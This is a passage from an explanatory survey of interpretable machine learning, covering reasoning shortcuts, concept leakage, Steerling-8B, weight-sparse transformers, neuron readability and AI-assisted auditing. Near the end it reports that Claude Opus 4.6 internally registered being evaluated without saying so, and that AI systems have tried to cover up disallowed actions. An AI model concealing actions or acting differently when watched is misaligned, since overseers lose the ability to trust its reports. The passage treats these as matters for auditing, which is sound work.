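|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Actions, with an entropy penalty | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Actions and correct concepts | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Correct concepts only | 64.8 | 60.3 |

Supplying the correct concepts made the labels much more accurate but the actions slightly less accurate. A developer who selected the model with the best actions would choose one with poor concepts.

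### Finding and preventing shortcuts

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, assembled tasks in arithmetic, logic and driving that are known to allow shortcuts. In one, the network reads a row of bits and a logical formula determines the answer. The formula "(A or B) and (A or not B)" is equivalent to A, so the network can label B arbitrarily and still answer correctly. They conclude that learning good concepts is far from solved, for ordinary neural networks as well as neurosymbolic systems.

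The benchmark includes a program that estimates the number of shortcuts in a task before anyone trains a model. It turns the rules and training cases into a logical formula and counts the solutions. A designer can use the estimate to decide whether to add rules or data. For example, a rule that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once makes it harder to confuse pedestrians with red lights, provided that some training images show a pedestrian and a green light together. But arithmetic has no missing rule to add. The program assumes that the network processes separate objects separately, because the calculation would otherwise be too large.

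The most direct remedy is to label the concepts in the training data. This can be expensive, and in the worst case people have to label every combination. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) instead proposes comparing each input with just a few labelled examples of each concept. This substantially reduces the number of shortcuts if inputs showing the same concept cluster in the network's internal representation. The paper also reports that remedies without concept labels, such as reconstruction, fail on harder tasks like those in the benchmark. Takemura and Inoue (2026) found in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* that how designers connect the rules to the network also matters.

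The survey by Marconato and colleagues lists ten kinds of remedy, but none of those that researchers had tried on real driving data prevented all shortcuts, not even concept supervision. In the experiment above, the labels were part of the problem, because people had often marked the concepts needed for a left turn as absent when they were present.

If shortcuts remain, a method called bears can show the reader which names to distrust, although it does not correct them. It trains five to ten networks and encourages them to learn different labellings. If one network labels pedestrians as red lights and another does the reverse, averaging their predictions gives low confidence in both concepts. All the networks label green lights the same way, because the rule leaves only one way to label them.

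These remedies assume that the rules are fixed and correct. If a system learns its rules along with its concepts, far more wrong combinations can fit the data, because an error in a rule can cancel out an error in a label. According to the survey, supplying the correct concepts can then make the labels accurate, but the system may still learn the wrong rules.

### Hidden information in concept scores

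An accurate concept can also mislead a reader. In many concept bottlenecks, the final step uses scores between 0 and 1 instead of yes-or-no answers, and the model can learn to encode information that the concepts' names don't cover in small differences between scores. Researchers call this *leakage*.

Suppose that, among applicants with equally long credit histories, the lender's network gives "long history" a score of 0.9 for those who are likely to repay and 0.6 for those who are not. Both scores are above 0.5, so an auditor who compares them with the credit files will find no errors. But if the final step approves applicants only when 10 × "long history" is above 7.5, it accepts the first group and refuses the second. The second group is refused because of something else the network found in the bank statements, but the formula shows credit history as the reason.

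Scores can carry far more information than yes-or-no concepts. Three yes-or-no concepts can distinguish at most eight kinds of applicant, while three scores with two decimal places can distinguish more than a million. If training rewards correct final answers as well as correct concepts, it can push the network to use that extra capacity to improve its answers.

The driving results are consistent with leakage. DeepProbLog scored 64.8 for actions when its network learned only from the correct concepts, and 68.2 when the network also learned from the actions. The score for concepts barely changed, from 60.3 to 60.5. The extra 3.4 points may have come from information in the probabilities that a score for yes-or-no answers does not measure. But Marconato and colleagues did not test for leakage, and the network may instead have become better at the concepts that matter most for the actions and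 worse at others.

Some designs openly use information beyond the named concepts. A concept bottleneck in the same experiment also learned unnamed concepts and combined them with the named ones in a weighted sum. It scored 70.8 for actions and 62.1 for concepts, both higher than DeepProbLog with concept supervision. A reader who looks only at the named concepts in such a model will miss part of the reason for its decisions.

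Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before the final step would prevent the kind of leakage in the lending example. But the final step could then no longer account for genuine uncertainty, such as that caused by a hard-to-read bank statement. The network could still give a wrong yes-or-no answer whenever that improved the final decision.

### When each test is a prompt

A developer can avoid training a network for each concept by using one that already recognises many things. In *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Barnaby, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a one-line program crops photographs around people next to baseball bats. The program is meant to find people *holding* bats, and a reader can see in the code that "next to" is an approximation. But in one photograph the object detector misses a bat, so the program leaves out the person holding it, and a reader can't tell this from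 the code.

Such errors can also make a learner reject the right program. If a user supplies the correct crops for that photograph, the program's output does not match them, so an ordinary search discards the program. Barnaby and colleagues therefore let the detector return several possible answers and ask the user about the important ones. Their method found the intended program in 98% of 112 tasks, compared with at most 65% for earlier methods.

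Language models allow the tests to be written in plain English. *Large Language Models Are Interpretable Learners* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2025) introduced LLM-based Symbolic Programs, decision trees whose tests are prompts. A language model first writes a rule summarising how the classes differ in a set of labelled examples. The model then applies the rule to each example, and the software sorts the examples by its answers. The process repeats on the branch with the most errors.

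The researchers tested the method on pictures of creatures from a video game that came out after the models' training data ended. The programs classified 95.7% correctly, compared with 84.3% for a tree that compares parts of each picture with stored image patches. People who followed the written rules were right 90.4% of the time, compared with 72.7% for people who used the image patches.

This is better evidence about names than most systems offer, because people could hardly have done so well if the words in the rules meant something quite different to the language model. But the experiment compared people's final answers with the correct ones, so it does not show whether people and the model agreed on each test. The creatures also have distinctive features that are easy to describe. On written descriptions of similar bird species, the programs averaged between 61% and 80% accuracy, depending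 on the group of birds.

The trees stayed small, and most reached an answer within three steps. This counts only the prompts, not the calculation the language model does to evaluate each one, which is far too large for anyone to follow. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the model's conversion of raw input into concepts is not interpretable, and compare it to human perception. For example, a lender could use the test "Does the applicant's letter describe a temporary problem, such as an illness?" Anyone can read this question, but neither the prompt nor the tree shows how the model will classify a letter about a long illness that is slowly improving.

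In prompt-symbolic systems, a prompted language model extracts facts from the input and an ordinary program reasons about them. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with networks trained through the program, as in the digit task. The trained networks were more accurate on three of the five tasks, and the prompted models on the other two.

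One of the tasks where training did better was identifying plants from photographs of leaves. The program was a decision tree, taken from a forestry database, that asks about a leaf's edge, shape and texture. Stein and colleagues looked at photographs that the trained system had classified correctly and the prompted one had not. The trained network had described all the features correctly in only 16% of these cases, according to human judges. The judges rejected its descriptions of the edge in 59% of cases and of the shape in 60%. They could not agree on texture, which suggests that the photographs did not show it clearly.

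These figures cover only the cases where the prompted system failed, so they do not measure the trained network's overall error rate. They do show that some of its advantage came from reporting whatever features led the tree to the right plant. The prompted model had no such training, and more often failed by reporting how the leaf looked. In one photograph, a folded leaf from a species with elliptical leaves looked oblong. The prompted model called it oblong, and the tree gave the wrong answer.

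A prompted model's errors can still change even if the program doesn't. If the lender switches to a newer language model, the question about temporary problems will stay the same, but the new model may answer it differently for some applicants. The lender would have to run both models on the same letters to find out which applicants are affected.

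## Can a neural network be trained to stay interpretable at scale?

Because a readable prompt does not make the network that answers it readable, some researchers constrain the network itself during training so that it has to work in a form people can follow. The largest attempt is Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. Guide Labs, in *Steerling-8B* (2026), called it the first interpretable model that can trace any word it produces to its input, to concepts people understand and to its training data.

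The company also measured how interpretability changes with computing power. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that their models became easier to understand as they grew, whereas decision trees usually become harder to read.

### How Steerling-8B splits a prediction

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many layers of calculation turn the text into a list of numbers called the hidden state, and a final linear step converts the hidden state into a score for every possible token. Steerling fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64, while most language models predict one token after another, but the final step is the same.

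Madsen and colleagues put a concept module just before the final step. It writes the hidden state h as a sum,

h = k + u + ε,

where k comes from 33,732 named concepts, u comes from 101,196 unnamed ones, and ε is the residual, meaning whatever is left over. Because the final step is linear, each token's score splits in the same way. Suppose the model gives the word "loan" a score of 6.0. The concept "banking" might supply 2.5 of this, "contracts" 1.0, an unnamed concept 1.8 and the residual 0.7. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts can contribute to a score.

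These contributions are exact, but the equation would still hold if the module found no concepts and left the whole hidden state in the residual. The training therefore rewards the model for detecting the right named concepts, for using unnamed concepts to cover what the named ones miss, and for keeping the two groups from carrying the same information. It also randomly drops the residual so that the model relies on it less.

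### Where the names come from

To learn to detect named concepts, the model needs training text labelled with those concepts. The researchers had a language model tag 44 million short passages, which produced about 14 million different tags. Software grouped similar tags and discarded incoherent groups. A language model then named the remaining groups, and further steps merged near-duplicates. A smaller model then labelled about 11 billion passages with these concepts.

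Madsen and colleagues tested some of the names on people. Participants saw words that were unusually common in passages with a given concept. Across 100 concepts, participants judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and called them incoherent or noisy in 17%. For 34 of these concepts, people then rated possible names without knowing where they came from. The software's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other participants averaged 3.50, and names taken from similar but different concepts averaged 2.72 or less.

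The names are therefore about as good as the ones people would write. But this experiment compared names with training text, so it does not show what the concepts mean inside Steerling. The labels were also rough. When a language model rated their relevance to new passages, they averaged 2.94 out of 5, where 2 meant "weakly present" and 3 "moderately present".

### Four measures of interpretability

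| Measure | What it captures | Better if |
|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Error in detecting which named concepts a passage contains | Lower |
| Independence loss | Overlap between the information in named and unnamed concepts | Lower |
| Concept contribution | Share of a token's score that comes from concepts, not the residual | Higher |
| Concept alignment | How well the words a concept promotes match its name, as rated from 1 to 5 by a language model | Higher |

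Concept loss is hard to interpret because any given passage contains very few of the 33,732 concepts. The labelling model assigned about eight concepts per passage in its own test. At that rate, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would score about 0.002. Steerling also scores 0.002, so its score alone doesn't show that it detects concepts well.

Concept contribution is

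(|named| + |unnamed|) ÷ (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|),

where the vertical bars mean that negative amounts count as positive. In the "loan" example, this is 5.3 ÷ 6.0, or 88%. But if named concepts add 10 to a score, unnamed ones subtract 9 and the residual adds 1, the contribution is 95%, even though the final score is only 2 and the residual is half of it.

### Predicting Steerling from smaller models

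Madsen and colleagues trained models that predict the next token and models that fill in hidden ones, each with and without the concept module. The networks ranged from about 10 million to 5 billion parameters, not counting the module. For each of four computing budgets, the researchers trained models of several sizes, giving the larger ones less text.

They then fitted each measure m to the amount of computation C with

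m = e ± A × C^−β,

where e is the value the measure approaches as computation grows, and A and β describe how far away it starts and how quickly it gets there. A second version has separate terms for the number of parameters and the amount of text. Both versions gave predictions for Steerling.

| Measure | Predicted from computation | Predicted from size and text | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
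| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Concept alignment | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

In the smaller models, all four measures improved with more computation. Larger models were better at separating named concepts from unnamed ones, and more text improved alignment. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) presents these results as evidence against the common expectation that larger models are harder to interpret.

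The company's article also describes Steerling's independence loss as better than predicted, but it was better only than the prediction from computation alone. The version with separate terms fitted the smaller models better, and Steerling's independence loss was about two and a half times what that version predicted.

The evidence at large scale comes from one model, Steerling. The small models with a concept module used between 10^19 and about 3 × 10^20 arithmetic operations, a 31-fold range. Steerling used 7.6 × 10^22, about 250 times the top of that range. The paper's claim to cover three orders of magnitude therefore seems to depend on including Steerling.

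It is also uncertain how much the module reduces capability. In the small runs, prediction error fell at least as fast with added computation in models with the module as in models without it, so Madsen and colleagues conclude that the loss does not grow with scale. They acknowledge that the smallest models exaggerate this trend, because the module made up about 89% of their parameters, compared with 4% of Steerling's. Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six ordinary models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, had averages from 48.2% to 67.3%. A fairer comparison would need an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same text.

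### Did Steerling become easier to understand?

Steerling's training did not closely follow the trends from the small models. Alignment peaked near 4 in the first third of the 1.2-trillion-token main training run, then fell to 3.73. Training on more text after the peak did not bring the concepts closer to their names.

The two groups of concepts also became entangled. Independence loss stayed low for most of the run, then rose sharply in the final third and peaked at about 2.7. Early in training, the software often replaced the model's predicted concepts with the correct ones. Later it did so less often and hid more of the text. Madsen and colleagues think this combination caused the entanglement, which they had not seen in smaller tests.

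They followed the main run with mid-training, a shorter stage on 150 billion tokens with a revised penalty for overlap.

| Measure | After main training | After mid-training | After training to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence loss | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Concept contribution | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Concept alignment | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The instruction-following version, which most people would talk to, has the most entangled concepts. If a named and an unnamed concept carry the same information, a reader cannot tell from their separate contributions how much that information mattered.

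The high contribution figures are also weak evidence that the model relies on its named concepts, because a model that used only unnamed concepts could score a perfect 1. In a smaller test model, storing the unnamed concepts in compressed form lowered the contribution from about 0.90 to 0.80, while the alignment of the named concepts stayed the same. At least part of the contribution therefore depends on how much information the unnamed concepts can hold. Someone has to work out what the unnamed concepts mean after training, just as with the neurons of an ordinary network.

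Requiring the model to work without the residual would have raised the contribution to 1 by definition, but this requirement, at least, conflicted with capability. When the researchers tried it in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, fell from about 36% to 31%. They kept the residual, partly because they did not know how much the drop in accuracy would grow in a larger model.

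Leakage can also affect the named concepts, as in other concept bottlenecks. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes information about gender. The four measures would probably not detect this kind of leakage.

The module is also only the last step before the output. The 32 layers beneath it are an ordinary opaque network with about 96% of the parameters. *Steerling-8B*, a forum post with the same title as the company's announcement, objects that training on concept labels could make a model look interpretable without the concepts really affecting its decisions. The concepts do affect the output, because the final step adds them up. But the layers below could compute an answer first and then activate concepts that lead to it. If Steerling advised against a loan, its user might see a large contribution from "financial risk" without learning what in the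 application had activated that concept.

Steerling can also estimate which input words mattered by comparing them with the hidden tokens from its training. This narrows the search but does not describe the calculation between input and output. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim the whole model is understandable.

Nobody has shown that people can use these explanations to predict what Steerling will do. In the apartment experiment, people found a model harder to predict when they could see the effects of all eight of its inputs, and a single Steerling score can depend on 160 concepts.

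### Can people control the model through its concepts?

If a direction in the hidden state represents a concept, adding more of that direction should change what the model writes. Madsen and colleagues tested this kind of steering on 72 concepts. A language model rated each output from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the concept and, separately, on the quality of the writing.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
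|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, before mid-training | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt, before mid-training | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering, before mid-training | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Before mid-training, steering expressed concepts more strongly than prompting did, but produced much worse writing. About a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength. The model had not been steered during training, so it did not respond to steering reliably, even though it used the same directions in its own predictions.

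During mid-training, the researchers added concept directions to the hidden state and rewarded the model for activating those concepts and using related words. Both scores improved, but the combined score only about matched what a simple prompt had achieved earlier, and the steered text was still less fluent than the prompted text.

Outside tests of Steerling are scarce. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, asked it to identify urgent cases in descriptions of patients. It recognised 47 of 132 urgent cases written by a physician. The researchers then changed the strengths of 20 concepts associated with each type of emergency. The best version of this corrected 17 of the 85 missed cases but lost 25 of the 47 recognised ones. Changing random concepts instead corrected 26 and lost 29, which was not significantly different, statistically, from changing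 the chosen concepts.

Basu and colleagues see this as a failure of concept steering, but Steerling may have been bad at the task. A model that flagged 36% of urgent cases at random each time would correct about 30 misses and lose about 30 correct flags between runs, close to what happened with the random concepts. Steerling's first release was a base model, which isn't trained to follow instructions. The researchers also set concept strengths directly, whereas Guide Labs' tests added concept directions in several layers. The result doesn't support the company's claims about control, but it is only weak evidence against them.

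### Networks that convert to Python

A stricter constraint can make every layer readable. *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023) restricts transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to settings that correspond to statements in a readable programming language. As with logic gates, the method trains a smoothed version first, then converts it to discrete choices.

Software then translates the network into a Python program that behaves identically. The researchers could use an ordinary debugger to pause this program at any line and trace the cause of a wrong answer. Steerling's concept module doesn't allow comparable inspection of the layers beneath it.

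A program that exactly translates a network can still be hard to read, because the conversion does not ensure that the program is short or that its variables stand for anything familiar. The original experiments used small tasks, such as sorting short sequences, so they do not show what a program for general language would look like.

*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) cites a 2025 adaptive version of the method and a tool that turns the programs into logical formulas for automatic verification. Such a tool could help with programs too long to read, provided people can state which properties to check.

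### Keeping one weight in a thousand

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make a network's connections readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

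The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two ways to continue some code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do it. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

One circuit decides whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 parts and nine connections and works in two steps:

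1. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records its type with a positive number for double and a negative number for single.
2. A later part of the network uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

Another circuit counts how deeply a list is nested inside other lists. It averages a signal from opening brackets over all the text so far, then checks whether the average is high enough. This mechanism suggested that a long list would dilute the average and make the model choose the wrong closing brackets. Tests confirmed this, and long lists caused the same error in ordinary networks of similar ability.

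This is better evidence of understanding than a readable label, because the researchers used what they had read to predict a mistake. They also checked that the model relied on the circuits to do the tasks. The model still did the tasks when they froze everything outside a circuit at its average value, but did much worse when they disabled the circuit itself.

Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits in detail, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Setting more weights to zero made circuits smaller but the model less capable. Enlarging the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller and the model more capable, but they had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also describe these sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match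 the most capable systems.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights instead of circuits. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary networks. But one weight can belong to many circuits and do something different in each, so a reader would also have to learn how the weights work together. Even at one minute per weight, reading ten million weights would take a person about 83 working years.

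## Is a large symbolic model easier to understand than a neural network?

Steerling and the sparse transformers still have far more parts than anyone could study. Some researchers would rather build AI from rules, programs or probabilistic models than from matrices of weights. Others expect any model with as much knowledge as a large language model to be very hard to understand, whatever its form. Nobody has built a symbolic model with that much knowledge, so both sides argue from smaller systems.

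### Does the difficulty come from the matrices or from the world?

AI safety researchers often complain about "giant inscrutable matrices". *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (1a3orn, 2023) argues that the matrices have little to do with why the models are hard to understand. An image network learns to detect lines, then eyes, then faces, because images contain them. Text can describe anything that exists or might exist, so a model that predicts text well has to represent much of the world. 1a3orn therefore predicts that any model as good as a transformer at predicting text will be very hard to interpret at first.

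1a3orn also doubts that general intelligence is possible without a huge number of simple connected units, since evolution and engineers have both failed to produce it any other way. Among such systems, matrices are fairly convenient to study. Researchers can look up any weight in a digital network, whereas biological neurons fire at different times and measuring the strength of a single connection between them can be a major undertaking.

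This explains why a model of the world has to be large, but the model's form can still affect how easy it is to understand. Computing parity takes a huge decision tree but only one line of code, and Shapiro found his structured chess trees much easier to follow than unstructured ones of similar size.

Replying to Wentworth's argument that symbolic models look readable mainly because of their labels, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepted that a probabilistic model might match a neural network with fewer parts. But a model with general intelligence would still have millions, billions or even trillions of parts, and Byrnes expected it to be unreadable without a revolutionary advance in interpretability. In a later post, Byrnes wrote that "Node 484280985 connects to Node 687664334 with weight 0.034" is no clearer in a causal diagram than in a network. Byrnes also rejected the idea that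 175,000 parameters might be enough, because an average adult knows 20,000 words, which would leave fewer than nine parameters per word for everything the person knows.

### Large systems that people can find their way around

A researcher in probabilistic programming, which uses programs to represent uncertainty, answered Byrnes with examples of large symbolic models already in use. The examples included the Unity game engine, the GLEAMviz epidemic simulator, and Pixar's RenderMan, which models how light forms an image. These may be too complex for any one person to understand, but the researcher considered them far more interpretable than learned networks. For example, a programmer who wants to know why objects in a game bounce too high can read the physics code and ignore the code for sound.

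These systems show that a symbolic model can be very large and still useful to readers. However, people designed them piece by piece, and the researcher conceded that program synthesis was still at an early stage in producing anything similar. PoE-World has since learned a model of more than 4,000 lines, but the paper did not test whether people could navigate it. Human authorship does not guarantee that a large model is easy to understand either, as the engineers who maintained XCON found.

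Other replies to Byrnes concern how a model uses its knowledge. In a causal model, a standard procedure updates the probabilities when new evidence arrives. A reader who doesn't know what a node stands for still knows that it has a probability, which other nodes affect it, and how the procedure will use it. Training a language model produces both the knowledge and the ways of using it, mixed together in the same weights, so a researcher has to discover both.

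Most of this dispute is about degree. Byrnes and the probabilistic programmer agree that symbolic models are easier to read than networks, but disagree about whether they would be readable enough at the scale of general intelligence. 1a3orn doubts that any alternative is substantially easier. The point about inference concerns a difference in kind, because a reader who knows the inference procedure knows something about every part of the model, even if it has a billion parts, though they would still have to find out what those parts mean.

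### How long would it take to read a million rules?

Reading a million rules at ten seconds each would take about 2,800 hours, or 17 months of full-time work. A hundred people could divide them up and finish in 28 hours each. A large company or a regulator could afford this for an important model.

This does not include time for working out how the rules interact. A million rules form about 500 billion pairs, and at ten seconds per pair, the same hundred people would need almost 7,000 years. If each rule could affect only ten others, there would be five million pairs to check, which would take less than four weeks. The total number of rules therefore matters far less than how many others each rule can affect. A well-designed game engine keeps that number low, whereas in XCON any rule could change a memory that all the others read.

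A model at the upper end of Byrnes's range would be too large for one person to understand, even if its rules did not interact. Reading a billion rules would take about 1,400 working years, and reading a trillion would take 1.4 million.

### How opaque are neural networks now?

Whether symbolic models are easier to understand also depends on how well people can read neural networks, and researchers became more optimistic about this in 2026. Much of the new work concerns neurons, units that each combine many inputs into a single number, called an activation. Researchers had long considered most neurons unreadable because they seemed to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, a project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

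Nick Cammarata started that project and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on how many weak responses are included and what counts as one job.

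Cammarata also retrained an older image network with newer design features. The share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to at least 99%, with no change in the network's size or training data. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were all broadly readable. The smaller ones had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. In this experiment, larger networks had more parts to learn, but each part was no harder to understand.

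Researchers at Anthropic reached a similar conclusion by looking at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to a model's output. One neuron adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatically generated description of when this neuron activates does not mention John. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. Individual facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

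A description of a neuron is useful if it predicts what the neuron will do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because if a neuron responds to mentions of Colorado, for instance, few random passages will contain one. In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

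In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the forum user testingthewaters (2026) argues that these results depend on the texts the researchers used. People want to interpret models partly to predict bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so the descriptions should also work on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns absent from the model's training data.

### Neurons add up too

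Even if each neuron is readable, a model may use too many to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models needed per token to keep its prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary models, larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The last column of the table shows how long it would take to read descriptions of the neurons needed for one token, at ten seconds per description.

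| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 39 to 794 hours |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 86 to 519 hours |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 125 to 292 hours |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 336 to 472 hours |

The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons and needed 21.5% of them per token. Reading a short description of every neuron would take about 3,700 hours, not much longer than reading a million rules. But these descriptions are summaries that can be wrong, unlike the text of a rule, which is the complete rule. The model has about 20,000 parameters for every neuron, and the descriptions leave out its attention layers, which carry information from one token to another. A symbolic model also has a large advantage in explaining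 a single decision if only a few of its rules apply.

Understanding the parts of a large model has not yet given researchers a full account of how it works. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on producing such an account, but now concentrates more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people may learn less from reading what a model writes. Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Neither of these leading laboratories still treats full understanding as its main goal, though their decisions do not show that it is impossible.

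### Turning a network into a program

For very small networks, software can sometimes recover the whole algorithm. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, introduced MIPS, which converts recurrent networks into Python. A recurrent network reads a list one item at a time and keeps a running memory in the form of a few numbers. MIPS works in four steps:

1. It trains networks of different sizes on a task and looks for the smallest one that makes no mistakes.
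2. It rewrites the network's weights in a simpler form that gives the same results, and rounds weights that are almost whole numbers.
3. It groups the memory's values into clusters and works out which whole numbers or bits they represent. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 equal 1.5 × (1, 2, 4, 5) + 0.2, so the network may be storing 1, 2, 4 and 5.
4. It searches for simple formulas that describe how the memory changes and what the network outputs, then puts them into a Python loop.

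In a network that had learned to add binary numbers, about 10,000 recorded memory states formed four clusters, one for each combination of two bits. One bit was the current digit of the answer and the other was the carry, as in addition by hand.

MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 of the 62 from examples, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. Michaud and colleagues had removed any task that their networks failed to learn perfectly, so the result measures how often MIPS could translate a successful network, not how often the whole process would work on a new task.

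Before the second step, the weights usually looked random, because many different sets of weights give the same results. The matrices therefore did hide simple algorithms, which counts against 1a3orn's claim that the difficulty has almost nothing to do with deep learning. But MIPS would be hard to extend to large networks, because it matches clusters with bits by trying every possible assignment. There are 24 assignments for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four. And if 1a3orn is right about the domain, a program extracted from a large language model would be enormous, because it would have to include the information about the world stored in the model.

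### Can AI systems read large models for people?

An AI system could read a million rules far faster than a hundred people could, and then answer questions about them. There is some evidence that AI can help people search very large programs. In *Code Comprehensor*, Roychowdhury, Isaac and colleagues (2026) trained a search system on descriptions of code at several levels and on questions written by a language model. They found that this training made the system better at finding the code that matched a written query, both in OpenCV, an image-processing library, and in a private collection of five million lines of code.

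A regulator looking for every rule that affects older applicants would need a search of this kind. The regulator would also need a correct explanation of the code it found. In LILO's library, a language model misdescribed functions that were only a few lines long.

AI systems can also describe what is happening inside a network. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two language models together. One turns a network's activations into text, and the other is trained to reconstruct the activations from that text. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method found cases in which the model internally represented that it was being evaluated but did not mention this in its output. The paper checks these findings with other methods.

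One model is trained to explain activations in words, and a second to reconstruct the activations from the explanation. This training does not explicitly reward faithful explanations. If the second model can reconstruct the activations from a misleading sentence, the training does not push the first to correct it. Reasoning shortcuts arise in a similar way. The explanations became more informative during training, but someone who relies on one still needs independent evidence that it is true.

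AI readers can be useful even if they are not fully reliable. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent or a simple search to choose neurons relevant to a safety question. The neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models, but they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

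People who rely on an AI reader must trust that it hasn't made a mistake or left something out. They may also need to consider whether it would deliberately mislead them, since Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have tried to cover up disallowed actions. One precaution is to plant known faults in a model and check whether the AI reader reports them.

An AI's report on a symbolic model is easier to check than its report on a neural network. If the AI reports that three rules led to a loan refusal, a loan officer can read those rules in half a minute, and software can run them to confirm the result. Omissions from the report are harder to catch. A text search can confirm that no rule mentions age, but it will miss a rule that uses pension income as a substitute for age.

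For some questions, the AI reader could write a formal proof for separate software to check. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that language models are making formal verification of software feasible at a much larger scale. People would then have to trust the proof checker, but not the AI that wrote the proof. They would also have to read the proved statement and check that it covers what they care about. For example, a proof that the variable "age" never affects a decision would not show that the decision ignores age if another variable contained the applicant's date of birth.

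## Do safety plans that rely on transparent learners hold up?

Some researchers hope to make powerful AI safe by building it so that people can inspect what it has learned. Their plans differ greatly in how much people would have to read. In the most ambitious plan, researchers would have to navigate a complete model of the world. In others, software checks a proof about a system that nobody has read, and people only have to understand what has been proved.

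### The early case for transparent methods

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, an early paper on AI risk, Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank whose algorithm never sees applicants' race but still turns down qualified black applicants. If the algorithm is a complicated neural network, an auditor may never find out why, but if it is a decision tree, the auditor may discover that it penalises people who used to live in poor areas.

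This argument holds up fairly well as trees grow, because the auditor does not have to read the whole tree. Software can quickly check whether even a huge tree uses an address. The auditor would still need other records to show that addresses were standing in for race.

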